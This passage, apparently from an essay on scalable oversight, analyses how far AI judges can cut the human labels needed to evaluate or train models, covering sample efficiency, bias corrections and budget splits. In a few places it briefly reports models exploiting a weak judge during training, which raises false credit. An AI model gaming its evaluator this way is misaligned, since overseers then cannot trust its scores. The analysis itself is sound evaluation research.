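A lenient or harsh judge does not bias this estimate, as long as the sample is random. The judge's accuracy affects only the estimate's precision. If the judge usually gives the same score as the experts, the difference between their scores varies little from case to case, so a small sample is enough to measure it well. If the judge often gives a different score, the difference can vary more than the experts' own scores do, and the developer would do better to ignore the judge.

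A later version avoids this problem by giving the judge a weight, λ:

estimate = people's average on the sample + λ × (judge's average on the large set − judge's average on the sample)

Setting λ = 1 gives the original method, and setting λ = 0 uses only the human labels. With the best weight, the estimate is at least as precise as one from the human labels alone.

### How many labels the judge saves

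Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, measure the saving by the sample efficiency factor. This is how many times more reference labels the developer would need, without the judge, to reach the same precision. If the judge's scores are unlimited and λ has its best value, the factor is

1 ÷ (1 − ρ²)

where ρ is the correlation between the judge's scores and the reference labels. For pass-or-fail scores and a random sample, they prove that no other unbiased method can do better using the scores alone.

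The table applies the formula to a system that is right half the time and a judge that errs equally often on right and wrong answers. In that case, ρ is one less than twice the agreement. The last column gives the number of human labels needed to estimate the system's accuracy to within three percentage points, with 95% confidence.

| Judge's agreement | ρ² | Sample efficiency factor | Human labels needed |
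|---|---|---|---|
| No judge | – | 1 | 1,067 |
| 85% | 0.49 | 2.0 | 544 |
| 95% | 0.81 | 5.3 | 203 |
| 99% | 0.96 | 25 | 42 |

A judge that agrees with experts 85% of the time, as GPT-4 does on MT-Bench, only halves the number of human labels needed. The last row is too optimistic in practice, because a sample of 42 would contain no mistakes by the judge about two times in three, and the developer would then have little idea how often it errs.

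The number of human labels needed does not depend on how many answers the system produces. A random sample of 1,067 gives the same precision for 100,000 answers as for a hundred million. This is also true without a judge, so a developer who only wants to know an average never had to pay people to check every answer. Random sampling therefore provides most of the saving, and the judge reduces the remaining cost.

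### Judges no better than the system they assess

The factor depends on how the judge's error rate compares with the system's. Dorner and colleagues prove that it is at most 2 if the judge's agreement is at least 50% but no higher than the share of answers the system gets right.

If a system gets 900 of 1,000 answers right, a judge with 90% agreement makes 100 mistakes, as many as there are wrong answers. If all its mistakes are rejections of right answers, half of its 200 rejections are false, and the factor is 1.8. If it errs at the same rate on right and wrong answers, the factor is 1.6. A judge that passes every answer also has 90% agreement, but its factor is 1, so it saves no human labels.

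A better judge can reduce the number of human labels further. If it makes ε times as many mistakes as the system, where ε is 1 or less, it can cut the number of labels by a factor of at most 2/ε. To cut them to a tenth, the judge must therefore make no more than a fifth as many mistakes as the system.

This is a serious limit for the developer of the most capable model, who has no stronger judge. The theorem applies most directly to tasks where judging is about as hard as answering. On JudgeBench, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged about as accurately as they answered. The factor can exceed 2 where judging is much easier than answering, as it may be for a judge with a reference answer or a test result, or where the developer has plenty of data to train a specialised judge.

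Dorner and colleagues then calculated the best possible factor on real benchmarks, starting with MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions. They took models' recorded answers from a public leaderboard and used one model's answers as the answer key for another. The factor was below 2, and often well below, except when leading models judged the far weaker Llama 2 7B. It was below 2 even when GPT-4 judged the weaker Llama 3 70B.

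On MT-Bench, GPT-4 compared answers from six models, and the experts' majority vote served as the reference. The factor came close to 2 for some models but never reached it. On TruthfulQA, another question-answering benchmark, it stayed below 2 even when the strongest model judged the weakest.

The researchers also tried using the probability that Llama 3.1 405B gave to each answer instead of its verdict. This raised the factor for every model, but among the stronger ones only Llama 3 70B exceeded 2, and only slightly. They also analysed MMLU's 57 subjects separately, since a judge that is weaker overall may be stronger in some subjects. When GPT-4 judged two stronger models, the factor was below 2 in every subject. When those two models judged GPT-4, the factor exceeded 2 in six subjects with one judge and in one subject with the other.

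The models in these experiments date from 2024 or earlier, so the individual factors are out of date. The theorem still applies because it depends on the judge's accuracy relative to the system it assesses, and judges and systems have both improved. It also applies to crowdworkers, who are cheap, imperfect substitutes for experts. If they are no more accurate than the system, they can at best halve the number of expert labels needed.

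### Rare failures

Safety checks often look for rare events, which makes agreement a particularly poor guide. Suppose 1% of an agent's actions are harmful, and a judge catches 80% of these but also flags 1% of the safe ones. Out of 10,000 actions, it misses 20 of the 100 harmful ones and wrongly flags 99 safe ones. With 119 mistakes, its agreement is 98.8%, but its sample efficiency factor is only about 1.5.

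A judge that flagged 1% of actions at random would have 98.0% agreement and get the average exactly right. But it would not reduce the number of human labels needed, because its flags would carry no information about which actions are harmful. Dorner and colleagues prove that a judge can be this useless at any level of agreement from 50% up to, but not including, 100%.

The factor of 1.5 assumes the best weight λ. With λ = 1, the developer would need more human labels than without the judge, because the judge makes more mistakes than there are harmful actions.

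Rare failures also take more labels to measure. To estimate a harm rate of 1% to within 0.2 percentage points, people would have to review about 9,500 actions, which would cost about $1.2 million at $125 for a fifty-minute review. Using the judge reduces this to about 6,200 reviews and $770,000. At a harm rate of 0.1%, the same relative precision would take about ten times as many reviews without a judge. Better systems cost more to check this way because their failures are rarer and a judge is less likely to be more accurate than they are.

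### When the judge's price counts

The factor treats the judge's scores as free. Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, include the price of both raters and ask how to get the most precise average from a fixed budget. The judge scores every case, and people also label a random share p of them. The best share is

p = √((c ÷ h) × D ÷ (V − D))

where c is the judge's price per label, h is the human price, V is the variance of the human scores, and D is the average squared difference between the judge's score and the human one. For pass-or-fail scores, D is simply the rate of disagreement, and V is the share that pass times the share that fail. If D is close to V or above it, the judge isn't worth its price, and people should label everything.

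In the next table, half the answers pass (V = 0.25) and the judge disagrees with people 15% of the time. Costs are percentages of what human labels alone would cost for the same precision. In the last column, the developer first replaces the judge's verdicts of 1 and 0 with the probability that a person would pass the answer, here 0.85 and 0.15.

| Human price ÷ judge's price | Share of cases people label, raw verdicts | Cost, raw verdicts | Cost, adjusted verdicts |
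|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 37% | 93% | 86% |
| 100 | 12% | 70% | 61% |
| 1,000 | 4% | 63% | 54% |
| Free judge | close to 0% | 60% | 51% |

The share of answers that people label falls quickly, mostly because the judge scores more answers, but the number of human labels falls much less. Suppose a human label costs $1, a judge label costs $0.01, and the developer wants to measure accuracy to within three percentage points. Without the judge, people would have to label 1,067 answers, at a cost of $1,067. With the judge's raw verdicts, the cheapest plan is for the judge to score about 5,650 answers and people to label about 690 of them. That costs about $750, including $57 for the judge.

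This saving is much smaller than the price per label suggests. A judge that costs a hundredth as much as a person cuts the bill by 30%, and making it free saves only ten more percentage points. Improving its accuracy saves more. A judge that disagreed with people only 5% of the time would cut the bill to 42% of the original, even if its labels cost a twentieth as much as a person's. For this purpose, a developer should usually spend more on a better judge until its price becomes a substantial part of the bill.

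### Choosing which cases people check

People can learn more from each review if they concentrate on cases where the judge is likely to be wrong. Angelopoulos and colleagues also derive a rule for this: the probability that a person checks a case should be proportional to the square root of the judge's expected squared error on it, capped at 1. The calculation then weights each human label to account for how likely it was to be chosen, which keeps the estimate unbiased.

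In the agent example, people would check a flagged action about 11 times as often as an unflagged one. The number of reviews falls from 6,200 to about 2,700, which would cost $340,000, and the factor rises from 1.5 to 3.5. This doesn't contradict the theorem by Dorner and colleagues, which assumes every case has the same chance of review. Five-sixths of the reviews would still go to unflagged actions, because these include the harmful actions the judge missed. Only about one unflagged action in 490 is harmful, so measuring how many harmful ones there are takes many reviews.

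To use the rule, the developer must already know roughly how often the judge errs on each kind of case. Angelopoulos and colleagues suggest estimating these error rates from a similar dataset, or starting with 200 cases, all labeled by people. But if 1% of actions are harmful, 200 cases contain only two harmful ones on average, and none about 13% of the time. A safety check would need a larger trial, which uses up some of the saving.

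Their most impressive result is an estimate of how often GPT-4 beats Claude 2.1, where the targeted method reached a given precision with about 40% of the usual budget. However, the expensive rater was another model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, voting ten times on each pair, and the cheap one was a small model trained to predict its votes. The result is therefore evidence of savings on model calls, not on human labels. On a question-answering dataset with human labels, the judge helped, but targeting was little better than random selection. The judge's stated uncertainty varied too little from case to case and did not track its errors well.

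Kohli and Rao and Callison-Burch found that judges are often confidently wrong. People would seldom check those cases under the targeting rule, but each case still has some chance of review, so the errors make the estimate less precise without biasing it.

Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, offers a formula for planning the number of human reviews in advance. Let n* be the number of reviews that people alone would need, N the number of cases the judge rates, and n the number of those that people also review. Then

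N ÷ n* = 1 + (N ÷ n − 1) × (1 − ρ²)

In Kim's example, n* is 200 and ρ² is 0.7, which corresponds to about 92% agreement when half the cases pass. With 2,000 ratings from the judge, people need to review 65 cases. More ratings barely help, since people would still need to review 60 cases even if the judge's ratings were unlimited.

The value of ρ² has to be estimated from a trial, and an overestimate makes the result less precise than expected. If the true value in this example were 0.5, the 65 reviews would give the precision of about 126 reviews by people alone, not 200.

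Kim also considers dividing the cases into kinds that the judge handles well or badly. She cites a study of empathic communication in which agreement between experts and a model, measured by weighted kappa, ranged from 0.17 to 0.86 across 21 aspects. With 500 cases where ρ² is 0.8 and 500 where it is 0.3, the best plan needs 94 reviews, 33 of the first kind and 61 of the second. Reviewing both kinds at the same rate would take about 101. Dividing cases this way saved at most 12.9% in Kim's calculations. Targeting helps far more in the agent example because flagged and unflagged actions differ so much in how often they are harmful.

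### When a corrected judge beats people alone

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use an older correction, which Rogan and Gladen developed in 1978 for medical tests. It needs two rates, both estimated from human labels. Sensitivity, q₁, is the share of correct answers that the judge passes. Specificity, q₀, is the share of wrong answers that it fails. If the judge passes a share p of all answers, the estimate of the share that is really correct is

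(p + q₀ − 1) ÷ (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

A judge with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 70% passes 54% of the answers from a system that is right 40% of the time, and the formula turns this back into 40%. The same judge passes only 84% of the answers from a system that is right 90% of the time. Its uncorrected scores are therefore too high for weak systems and too low for strong ones, which makes the difference between them look smaller.

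The correction divides by q₀ + q₁ − 1, here 0.6, which magnifies any error in the rates. Suppose the developer has 200 human labels, the judge is free, and the system is right 40% of the time. The human labels alone would give an estimate of that 40% accurate to within 6.8 points. The Rogan-Gladen correction would be accurate only to within 9.3 points, so the developer would do better without the judge. Prediction-powered inference with the best weight would be accurate to within 5.5 points.

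Lee, Zeng and colleagues worked out when their correction is more precise than people alone. If the judge is equally accurate on correct and wrong answers, its accuracy must be above about 85.4%. Even then, the correction helps only if the system is neither very good nor very bad:

- With a 90% accurate judge, the system must be right between 17% and 83% of the time.
- With a 95% accurate judge, the range is 6% to 94%.
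- With a 99% accurate judge, it is about 1% to 99%.

For large random samples, this condition is the same as requiring ρ² to exceed 0.5, the point where the sample efficiency factor passes 2. By the theorem of Dorner and colleagues, a judge no better than the system it assesses cannot get past that point. With such a judge, the Rogan-Gladen correction gives no advantage over human labels alone, while prediction-powered inference may still save up to half the labels.

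Lee, Zeng and colleagues tested seven recent judges on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote on which of two anonymous models gave the better answer. None was accurate enough for the correction to beat human labels alone, although stronger judges such as Claude Opus 4.6 came closer. On AlpacaEval, another benchmark of chatbot answers, the much smaller GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough. Part of the reason may be that Chatbot Arena users have different tastes, so even an excellent judge could not predict individual votes very accurately.

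In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) try to get more from a very small number of human labels by estimating a system's failure rate and the judge's two error rates together. They keep the error rates within a range that the human-labelled sample makes plausible. This can introduce a small bias, but it prevents a few unlucky labels from producing an absurd correction. The average squared error was up to about 9% lower than with comparable methods, and up to about 30% lower when they also grouped cases by the judge's confidence. If squared error is inversely proportional to the number of labels, a 30% reduction is equivalent to having about 43% more labels. This helps most when labels are scarcest, but the number of labels people must provide stays at a similar order of magnitude.

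### Reusing labels for the next model

Developers assess many models, so it matters whether they can reuse the same human labels. Prediction-powered inference measures the judge's error on one system's mix of correct and wrong answers. The judge with 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity happens to give the right average for a system that is right 75% of the time, so its measured error is zero. A developer who applied that zero error to a new system that is right 50% of the time would estimate its accuracy at 60%.

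The Rogan-Gladen correction would give the right answer of 50%, because it uses the judge's two rates, which do not depend on the mix. Lee, Zeng and colleagues regard this as its main advantage. If the rates stayed the same from one model to the next, one set of human labels could be used to check many models, and the cost of checking would be nearly fixed.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows what happens when a judge's error rates differ between models. Suppose model A is right 60% of the time and model B 65%. The judge rejects 70% of each model's wrong answers, but it accepts 90% of A's correct answers and only 80% of B's, perhaps because B's style is unfamiliar.

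The judge then passes 66% of A's answers and 62.5% of B's. If the developer corrects both figures with the rates measured on A, A gets 60% and B gets 54%, so B, the better model, appears clearly worse.

Fiedler found a reversal of this kind in real data, using MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. He measured judges by sensitivity plus specificity minus one, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for guessing. On biology questions, the judge Gemma 4 31B scored 0.18 on answers from Gemma 3 12B and 0.53 on answers from Qwen 2.5 7B. A second judge, Mistral Large, scored 0.09 and 0.38, so the gap was not limited to a judge from the Gemma family. Applying the same correction to both models' biology results gave a negative difference between them, with high confidence, when the true difference was positive. On maths questions, the Gemma judge's scores were much closer, at 0.64 and 0.67.

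In Fiedler's simulations, the shared correction was worse than no correction when the rates differed enough between models. To find out whether the rates differ, the developer has to collect human labels for each model, which uses up part of the saving from sharing labels.

Reuse is especially risky when a model is trained against the judge. In the experiments by Mahmoud and colleagues, the weak judge gave false credit much more often as training went on, so error rates measured before such a run would be badly wrong by the end.

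*When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (Xu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) proves that, without human labels or other evidence, a developer cannot use comparisons between answers to correct a judge's known bias, such as a preference for elaborate answers. If elaborate answers win more often, they may be better or the judge may favour elaboration, and both explanations predict exactly the same verdicts. In tests on 48 sets of real verdicts, 26 times as many comparisons did not help tell these explanations apart.

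One remedy is to check the adjustment against a few answers with trusted labels. With ten or more of these, this check approved no harmful adjustment in 6,000 decisions. Another is to show the judge the same content in a plain and an elaborate version, so that any difference in the verdicts must come from the style. This second remedy needs no human labels, but it works only for biases that somebody has thought of and can vary separately from quality.

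### Single decisions and faulty references

All these methods estimate an average, such as a failure rate or a share of comparisons won. An accurate average can help a developer decide whether to release a model, but it does not identify which actions are harmful. In the agent example, the developer might know the harm rate is between 0.8% and 1.2%, while the judge still misses one harmful action in five.

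The methods do not make the judge's labels safe for training either. If a judge is 8 points too generous on average, subtracting 8 points from every score leaves the answers in the same order, so the model learns the same things as before. The result of training depends on which answers the judge gets wrong and whether the model can exploit those errors. A set of human labels large enough to correct the average can be far too small to reveal this.

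The calculations also assume that the reference labels are correct. Suppose 2% of actions are harmful and reviewers miss half of them. The estimate will settle near 1%, and more labels will only make the developer more confident in the wrong figure. The study by Saunders and colleagues showed that misses on this scale are realistic. Where experts disagree about quality, as they did in EuroExec, the result also depends on which experts the developer hires. Having a second expert check every reference label would double the cost of human labeling, which would cancel the largest possible saving from a judge that is no better than the system it evaluates.

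## How to divide a budget between people and judges

A third view lies between the claim that cheap AI judges remove the cost objection and the claim that they only move the cost elsewhere. On this view, judges do most of the labelling, people do the rest, and the people's share determines the cost of oversight.

### The ceiling on the saving

Suppose a project needs N labels, and a label costs h from a person and c from a judge. If people label everything, the bill is Nh. If the judge labels everything and people also label a share f of the cases, the bill is Nc + fNh, so it falls by a factor of

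1 ÷ (f + c/h)

Even with a free judge, the factor cannot exceed 1/f. The table gives the factor for several human shares.

| Share that people label | Judge costs 1/12 as much | Judge costs 1/100 as much | Free judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 4.3 | 6.3 | 6.7 |
| 7% | 6.5 | 12.5 | 14.3 |
| 6% | 7.0 | 14.3 | 16.7 |
| 2% | 9.7 | 33 | 50 |

If people label 15% of cases and a judge labels the rest at a hundredth of the cost per case, labeling is 6.3 times cheaper than having people label everything. Making the judge free would raise that factor only to 6.7, while halving the share that people label would nearly double it.

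The formula assumes that every human label costs the same. If people label only the hardest 6% of cases and spend three times as long on each, their labels cost 18% of the original bill, so the total cost can fall by at most a factor of 5.6.

The number of human labels needed also depends on whether people label a fixed share of an agent's actions or a fixed number. If they must label 6%, ten times as many actions need ten times as many human labels. But a random sample used only to measure an average can stay the same size as the number of actions grows.

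### A reward model that labels its own data

Huang, Fan and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Evolved Reward Learning for LLMs*, had a reward model supply most of its own training labels. They first trained it on 15% of a dataset's labels. The model then estimated the probability that each answer in the remaining pairs was good. The researchers kept the pairs in which one answer was above 0.55 and the other below 0.45, retrained the model on them, and repeated the process. When too few such pairs remained, they switched to pairs whose probabilities differed by more than 0.3, and stopped when there were too few of those as well.

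The table shows how often the reward models picked the answer marked as better in the dataset, averaged over three models of 7 to 13 billion parameters.

| Dataset | 15% of labels | 15%, then self-labelling | All labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (helpful and harmless dialogue) | 57.5% | 69.0% | 69.8% |
| Summaries | 59.0% | 67.7% | 67.8% |
| UltraFeedback (chatbot answers) | 63.5% | 72.4% | 73.3% |
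| Stack Overflow (programming answers) | 67.6% | 70.0% | 69.4% |

On average, self-labelling came within 0.3 points of using every label. If that holds elsewhere, a developer could cut its labelling bill to a little under a sixth.

Two of the four datasets are weak evidence for this. Huang and colleagues treat UltraFeedback's labels as human, but Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the dataset as synthetic. On Stack Overflow, using 15% of the labels worked nearly as well as using all of them, even before any self-labelling, which means much of the saving came from having more labels than the task needed.

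Self-labelling also cannot detect mistakes that the reward model makes confidently. The researchers' proof that the process converges assumes that confident labels are right more often than wrong. The largest of the three models scored on average 1.1 points below its full-data result, while the two smaller ones slightly exceeded theirs. Huang and colleagues think larger models may make better use of additional human labels, though they compared only three models, from different families.

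### Giving people the cases a judge gets wrong

Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, chose which cases people should label. The name stands for reinforcement learning from targeted human feedback, and the method works in rounds:

1. GPT-4o labels every pair of answers, following written instructions.
2. The researchers train a reward model on these labels. They then sort the pairs by how much higher the reward model scores the answer GPT-4o preferred. A large gap usually means that GPT-4o was right, while a small or negative one suggests a hard case or a mistake.
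3. Where the reward model contradicts GPT-4o most strongly, the researchers reverse the label without asking anyone. They spend the human labels on the doubtful cases next to these.
4. They train a new reward model on the human labels, each repeated four times, and on the GPT-4o labels that look most reliable. Then they sort the pairs again.

The researchers ran the rounds on a random quarter of each dataset, then had the final reward model label the whole dataset. With human labels for 6% of HH-RLHF, accuracy on new pairs rose from GPT-4o's 74.7% to 89.6%. With human labels for 7% of a dataset of Reddit summaries, it rose from 78.8% to 88.0%. When humans labeled 6% of the data, targeted labels improved accuracy about 16 times as much as randomly chosen ones on HH-RLHF, and about five times as much on the summaries.

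Xu and colleagues then trained a 3-billion-parameter model on each set of labels. Claude 3.5 Sonnet compared each model's answers with those of a model trained only by imitation. The table shows the share of comparisons in which Claude preferred the newly trained model's answer.

| Source of labels | HH-RLHF | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, with randomly chosen human labels | 52.5% | 59.8% |
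| GPT-4o, with targeted human labels | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| Human labels only | 55.7% | 60.2% |

The results suggest that targeted labelling is about as good as full human labelling, which would allow a saving of up to 14- to 17-fold. Targeted labelling leads by 2.4 and 2.1 points, but with about 4,000 test prompts per dataset, the margin of error for a difference is roughly 2.2 points.

However, the study took its "human" labels from existing datasets instead of collecting new ones. Xu and colleagues had cleaned these labels by training a reward model on all of the originals and reversing those that conflicted with its predictions. This changed 25% of the labels in HH-RLHF and 20% in the summaries. The cleaned labels trained better models, but making them required the full set of human labels, and they are probably easier for a reward model to predict than people's actual choices. The experiment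 therefore shows how few labels are enough if people answer as consistently as the cleaned data. Xu and colleagues argue that people would make fewer mistakes with less to label, but those people would be labelling the cases where mistakes are most likely.

What a budget achieves also depends on how the developer uses the labels it buys. In a test that started from the weaker GPT-4o mini, five rounds of targeted labelling raised accuracy on HH-RLHF from 75.0% to 87.7%. When the researchers neither repeated the human labels nor filtered out unreliable AI ones, accuracy reached only 75.8%, about the same as the 75.7% it reached without any human labels. Self-labelling improved Huang and colleagues' reward models much more, perhaps because those models started out far less accurate.

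### How small the human share can be

Routing means choosing whether a person or a model should label each case. Lambert reports that the best results on a broad range of tests, including some reasoning tasks, come from routing a set of challenging cases to people and most of the rest to models. He cites RLTHF and *Hybrid Preferences*, a 2025 paper by Miranda and colleagues. He adds that no study has focused on the right balance across broader domains.

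*ACT as Human* (2025) suggests a way to set the share of data that people label. If people could correct every wrong AI label and look at nothing else, that share would equal the model's error rate. In one experiment, GPT-4o labelled the data and then criticised its own labels to find likely mistakes for people to correct. With this ideal budget, the resulting classifiers fell short on all six datasets because GPT-4o overlooked some of its errors. Adding a 10% buffer almost closed the gap on four datasets and narrowed it on the other two.

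If that buffer is a tenth of all cases and the judge is right 85% of the time, people label 25% of cases and the bill can fall at most fourfold. If the judge is right 95% of the time, people label 15% and the bill can fall at most 6.7-fold. Two-thirds of the cases people label are then in the buffer, so the developer would gain more from better error detection than from a more accurate judge.

A router that sends people only the cases where AI judges are unsure or disagree misses errors that the judges all make confidently. Developers can catch some of these errors by also giving people a random sample of cases, which increases the share of the budget spent on people.

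Human labels can serve more than one purpose. *The Differential Reasoning Router* (2026), a paper on labelling for e-commerce, considers a new labelling task in which the cases passed to people also provide the ground truth for improving the prompts and rules. This spreads the cost of each label over future cases. But people see difficult cases more often than easy ones, so a developer that also uses these labels to measure average accuracy has to correct for how it selected the cases.

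*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes a very large project with a much smaller human share. People verified fewer than 500,000 pairs, a couple of per cent of the final data, and an automatic process selected tens of millions more. Adding 12 million pairs without careful selection had almost no benefit. At the stated price of $0.10 to $0.70 per human label, 500,000 labels would have cost at most $350,000.

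The human work also took about nine months, with a team of fewer than twenty annotators producing 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week. At 2,500 labels a week, the team would need more than a year to label all 161,000 pairs in HH-RLHF, and about four weeks to label 6% of them. Even when people label only a small share, their pace limits how often a developer can refresh its labels.

### When to buy cheap labels and when to buy good ones

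The methods so far are meant to reduce the share of a large dataset that humans label. A developer may instead have a fixed budget and need to decide which labels to buy. Mallen and Belrose (2024) studied this choice in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, using two-answer questions from tests of science knowledge, reading and common sense.

Mallen and Belrose trained Llama 3 8B on two kinds of label. Good labels were the correct answers and cost $1 each. Weak labels came from a much smaller model, Qwen-1.5 0.5B, and cost $0.10 each. These prices are fictitious, and they expect good labels to cost orders of magnitude more than a real dollar for the problems they have in mind. A budget of $256 could buy 256 good labels, 2,560 weak ones, or a mixture such as 128 good and 1,280 weak. They trained the model on the weak labels first and then on the good ones. The budget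 also had to cover the examples used to decide when to stop training.

The best choice depended on the budget:

- Up to $64, it was best to buy only weak labels. There was too little money for enough labels of either kind, so quantity mattered most.
- From $256 to $512, a mixture was best. The weak labels taught the model most of what they could, and then a dollar spent on good labels added more.
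- From about $1,024, it was best to buy only good labels. The developer could afford enough of them to train the model almost as far as it would go.

Mallen and Belrose found the same general pattern at three prices for weak labels. When the weak labels were more accurate, the mixture had less of an advantage because those labels worked better alone. As with the ceiling, making judges more accurate changes the best plan more than making them cheaper does.

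They also compared several ways to use the labels. The next table gives the accuracy of the best mixture for each budget, averaged over three sets of questions.

| Method | $17 | $65 | $257 | $1,025 | $4,097 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train on weak labels, then good ones | 60% | 70% | 77% | 82% | 87% |
| Same, with two worked examples in the prompt | 63% | 75% | 77% | 84% | 88% |
| Same, buying good labels for uncertain cases | 60% | 70% | 79% | 82% | 87% |
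| Worked examples only, no training | 58% | 58% | 58% | 58% | 58% |
| Weak share of labels, first method | 100% | 100% | 90% | 30% | 0% |

With a budget of $257, nine in ten labels were weak, but about half of the money went to good labels. With $1,025, 30% of the labels were weak, and they took up only about 4% of the spending, so the table is nearly consistent with buying only good labels at budgets of $1,024 or more, though that boundary comes from a slightly different set of tasks.

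Putting two worked examples in the prompt added as many as five points, even though their labels were weak. Buying good labels for the cases where the model was least certain added two points at $257, which is within the margin of error, and nothing at the other budgets. Labelling also couldn't start until the first stage of training had finished. Targeting helped Xu and colleagues far more, but they used it to correct a judge's likely mistakes, then used the corrections to clean the rest of the data.

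The budgets leave out the cost of the 8,000 correct answers used to train the small model that produced the weak labels. At the price of good labels, these answers would cost $8,000, almost twice the largest budget in the table. A developer that uses an existing model as its judge would not have to pay this, but one that trains a specialised judge might.

### A few very expensive labels

Larger models needed fewer good labels. Mallen and Belrose repeated the experiment with three models on MMLU, the set of exam questions, using weak labels that were 70.2% accurate. Between 256 and 1,024 good labels did not reliably bring out Llama 3 8B's knowledge, but they brought out most of the 70-billion-parameter version's. GPT-4o mini reached 92% with ten examples, the fewest that OpenAI's training service accepts.

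Mallen and Belrose think the models had already learned most of the answers from their original training data. A few labels are enough to show a model which knowledge the task needs, and a larger model has more of that knowledge. Mallen and Belrose call their evidence weak because OpenAI may have trained GPT-4o mini in ways that make these questions especially easy, and because OpenAI's training service differs from the method they used for the Llama models.

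If the pattern holds, it supports Shlegeris's suggestion that the best plan for very capable models may be to buy far fewer labels and spend much more on each. At $125 for a fifty-minute review, 1,024 labels cost $128,000. For the same total, a developer that needed only 16 labels could spend $8,000 on each, enough for 53 hours of work at $150 an hour. Experts could then spend more than a working week investigating each code change, instead of less than an hour reading it. Replacing people with a judge would save little in such a plan, but a judge could use the labels to assess millions of other changes.

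This works only if the model already has the relevant knowledge. Mallen and Belrose give the example of a model that writes complex software and may know whether its code contains a security flaw. Sixteen labels might teach it to report flaws it can recognise, but they could hardly teach it to recognise a new kind. One wrong label would also make up 6% of the training data. The developer would still need many more reference labels to find out whether the training had worked, so most of the spending on people would move from training to checking.

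The experiments also covered only choices between two answers. Mallen and Belrose did not test whether their methods could produce classifiers more than 99% accurate, which a developer might need before relying on one to block harmful actions. They say good labels could matter more at that level, because such labels settle unusual cases, or could matter less, if the model already understands the task very well.

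### Noise and bias

A developer choosing between the two sources can start from the rule of thumb in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that human labels are noisy but not very biased, while AI labels are the reverse. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) defines AI bias formally as any difference between the probability that the AI prefers one answer and the probability that a person does.

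A simple calculation shows why the size of the budget matters. Suppose a developer wants to know what share of users prefer one answer to another, and users are evenly split. The average of n independent human labels has an expected squared error of 0.25/n. A judge with a bias of b has a squared error of at least b², however many labels it supplies. The two are equal when

n = 0.25 ÷ b²

If a judge's estimate is off by 5 percentage points, n is 100, so no number of its labels is worth more than 100 human ones. If the estimate is off by only 1 point, n is 2,500. A developer that can afford only a few human labels may do better with the judge, while one with a larger budget gains more from people. This fits the results of Banerjee and colleagues, whose synthetic data brought most of its improvement within the first few hundred dollars spent.

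Lambert's rule holds best when raters understand the question, have a real opinion about it, and make different mistakes, which largely cancel out over many labels. It is less reliable for moral and social judgements. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that people often answer without having a settled opinion, make one up from cues in the question, or interpret the same question differently.

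In two datasets of human feedback, inconsistent answers leaned in a particular direction. Removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict about harm for 18.6% of prompts and shifted average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. If these raters had added only random noise, removing them should not have moved the average so far. Some of the change may reflect real differences of opinion between the raters who stayed and those who were removed, but collecting more labels from the same mix of people would not settle which average is right.

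Human evaluators also make errors in the same direction when they are all short of time or all prefer longer answers. In a study by Wen, Zhong and colleagues, hurried evaluators accepted far more wrong answers after a model had been trained for human approval. For such work, the low-bias source is a careful expert with enough time, who costs much more than the dollar or so that the rule's usual comparison assumes.

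### Spending on human data

Developers still pay for human labels even though judges are far cheaper. In the April 2025 edition of *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert writes that a smaller contract for human preference data costs about $500,000. The same money would buy 50 million labels from a judge at a cent each. He also writes that people remain essential for creating benchmarks and reference labels and for work at the limits of what models can do.

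These purchases do not prove that human labels are worth the price. Lambert notes that researchers have not studied whether human data gives finer control over a model in a real product. Companies also keep their methods private, so outsiders cannot compare what human and AI labels each contributed to the same model.

Total spending on people is a poor measure of how much work judges have taken over. Mallen and Belrose observe that recent models and benchmarks have required growing investment in subject-matter experts. If a developer replaces 100,000 ordinary labels at $1 each with 1,000 expert reviews at $125 each, it buys 99% fewer human labels but spends 25% more on them.

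Dismissals of raters are ambiguous for the same reason. A company may let crowdworkers go because an AI judge now does their job, because it needs specialists, or because it has moved the work to another contractor. To show that judges replaced people, we would need to know how many human and AI labels the company used before and after the dismissals, and whether the quality of its oversight changed.
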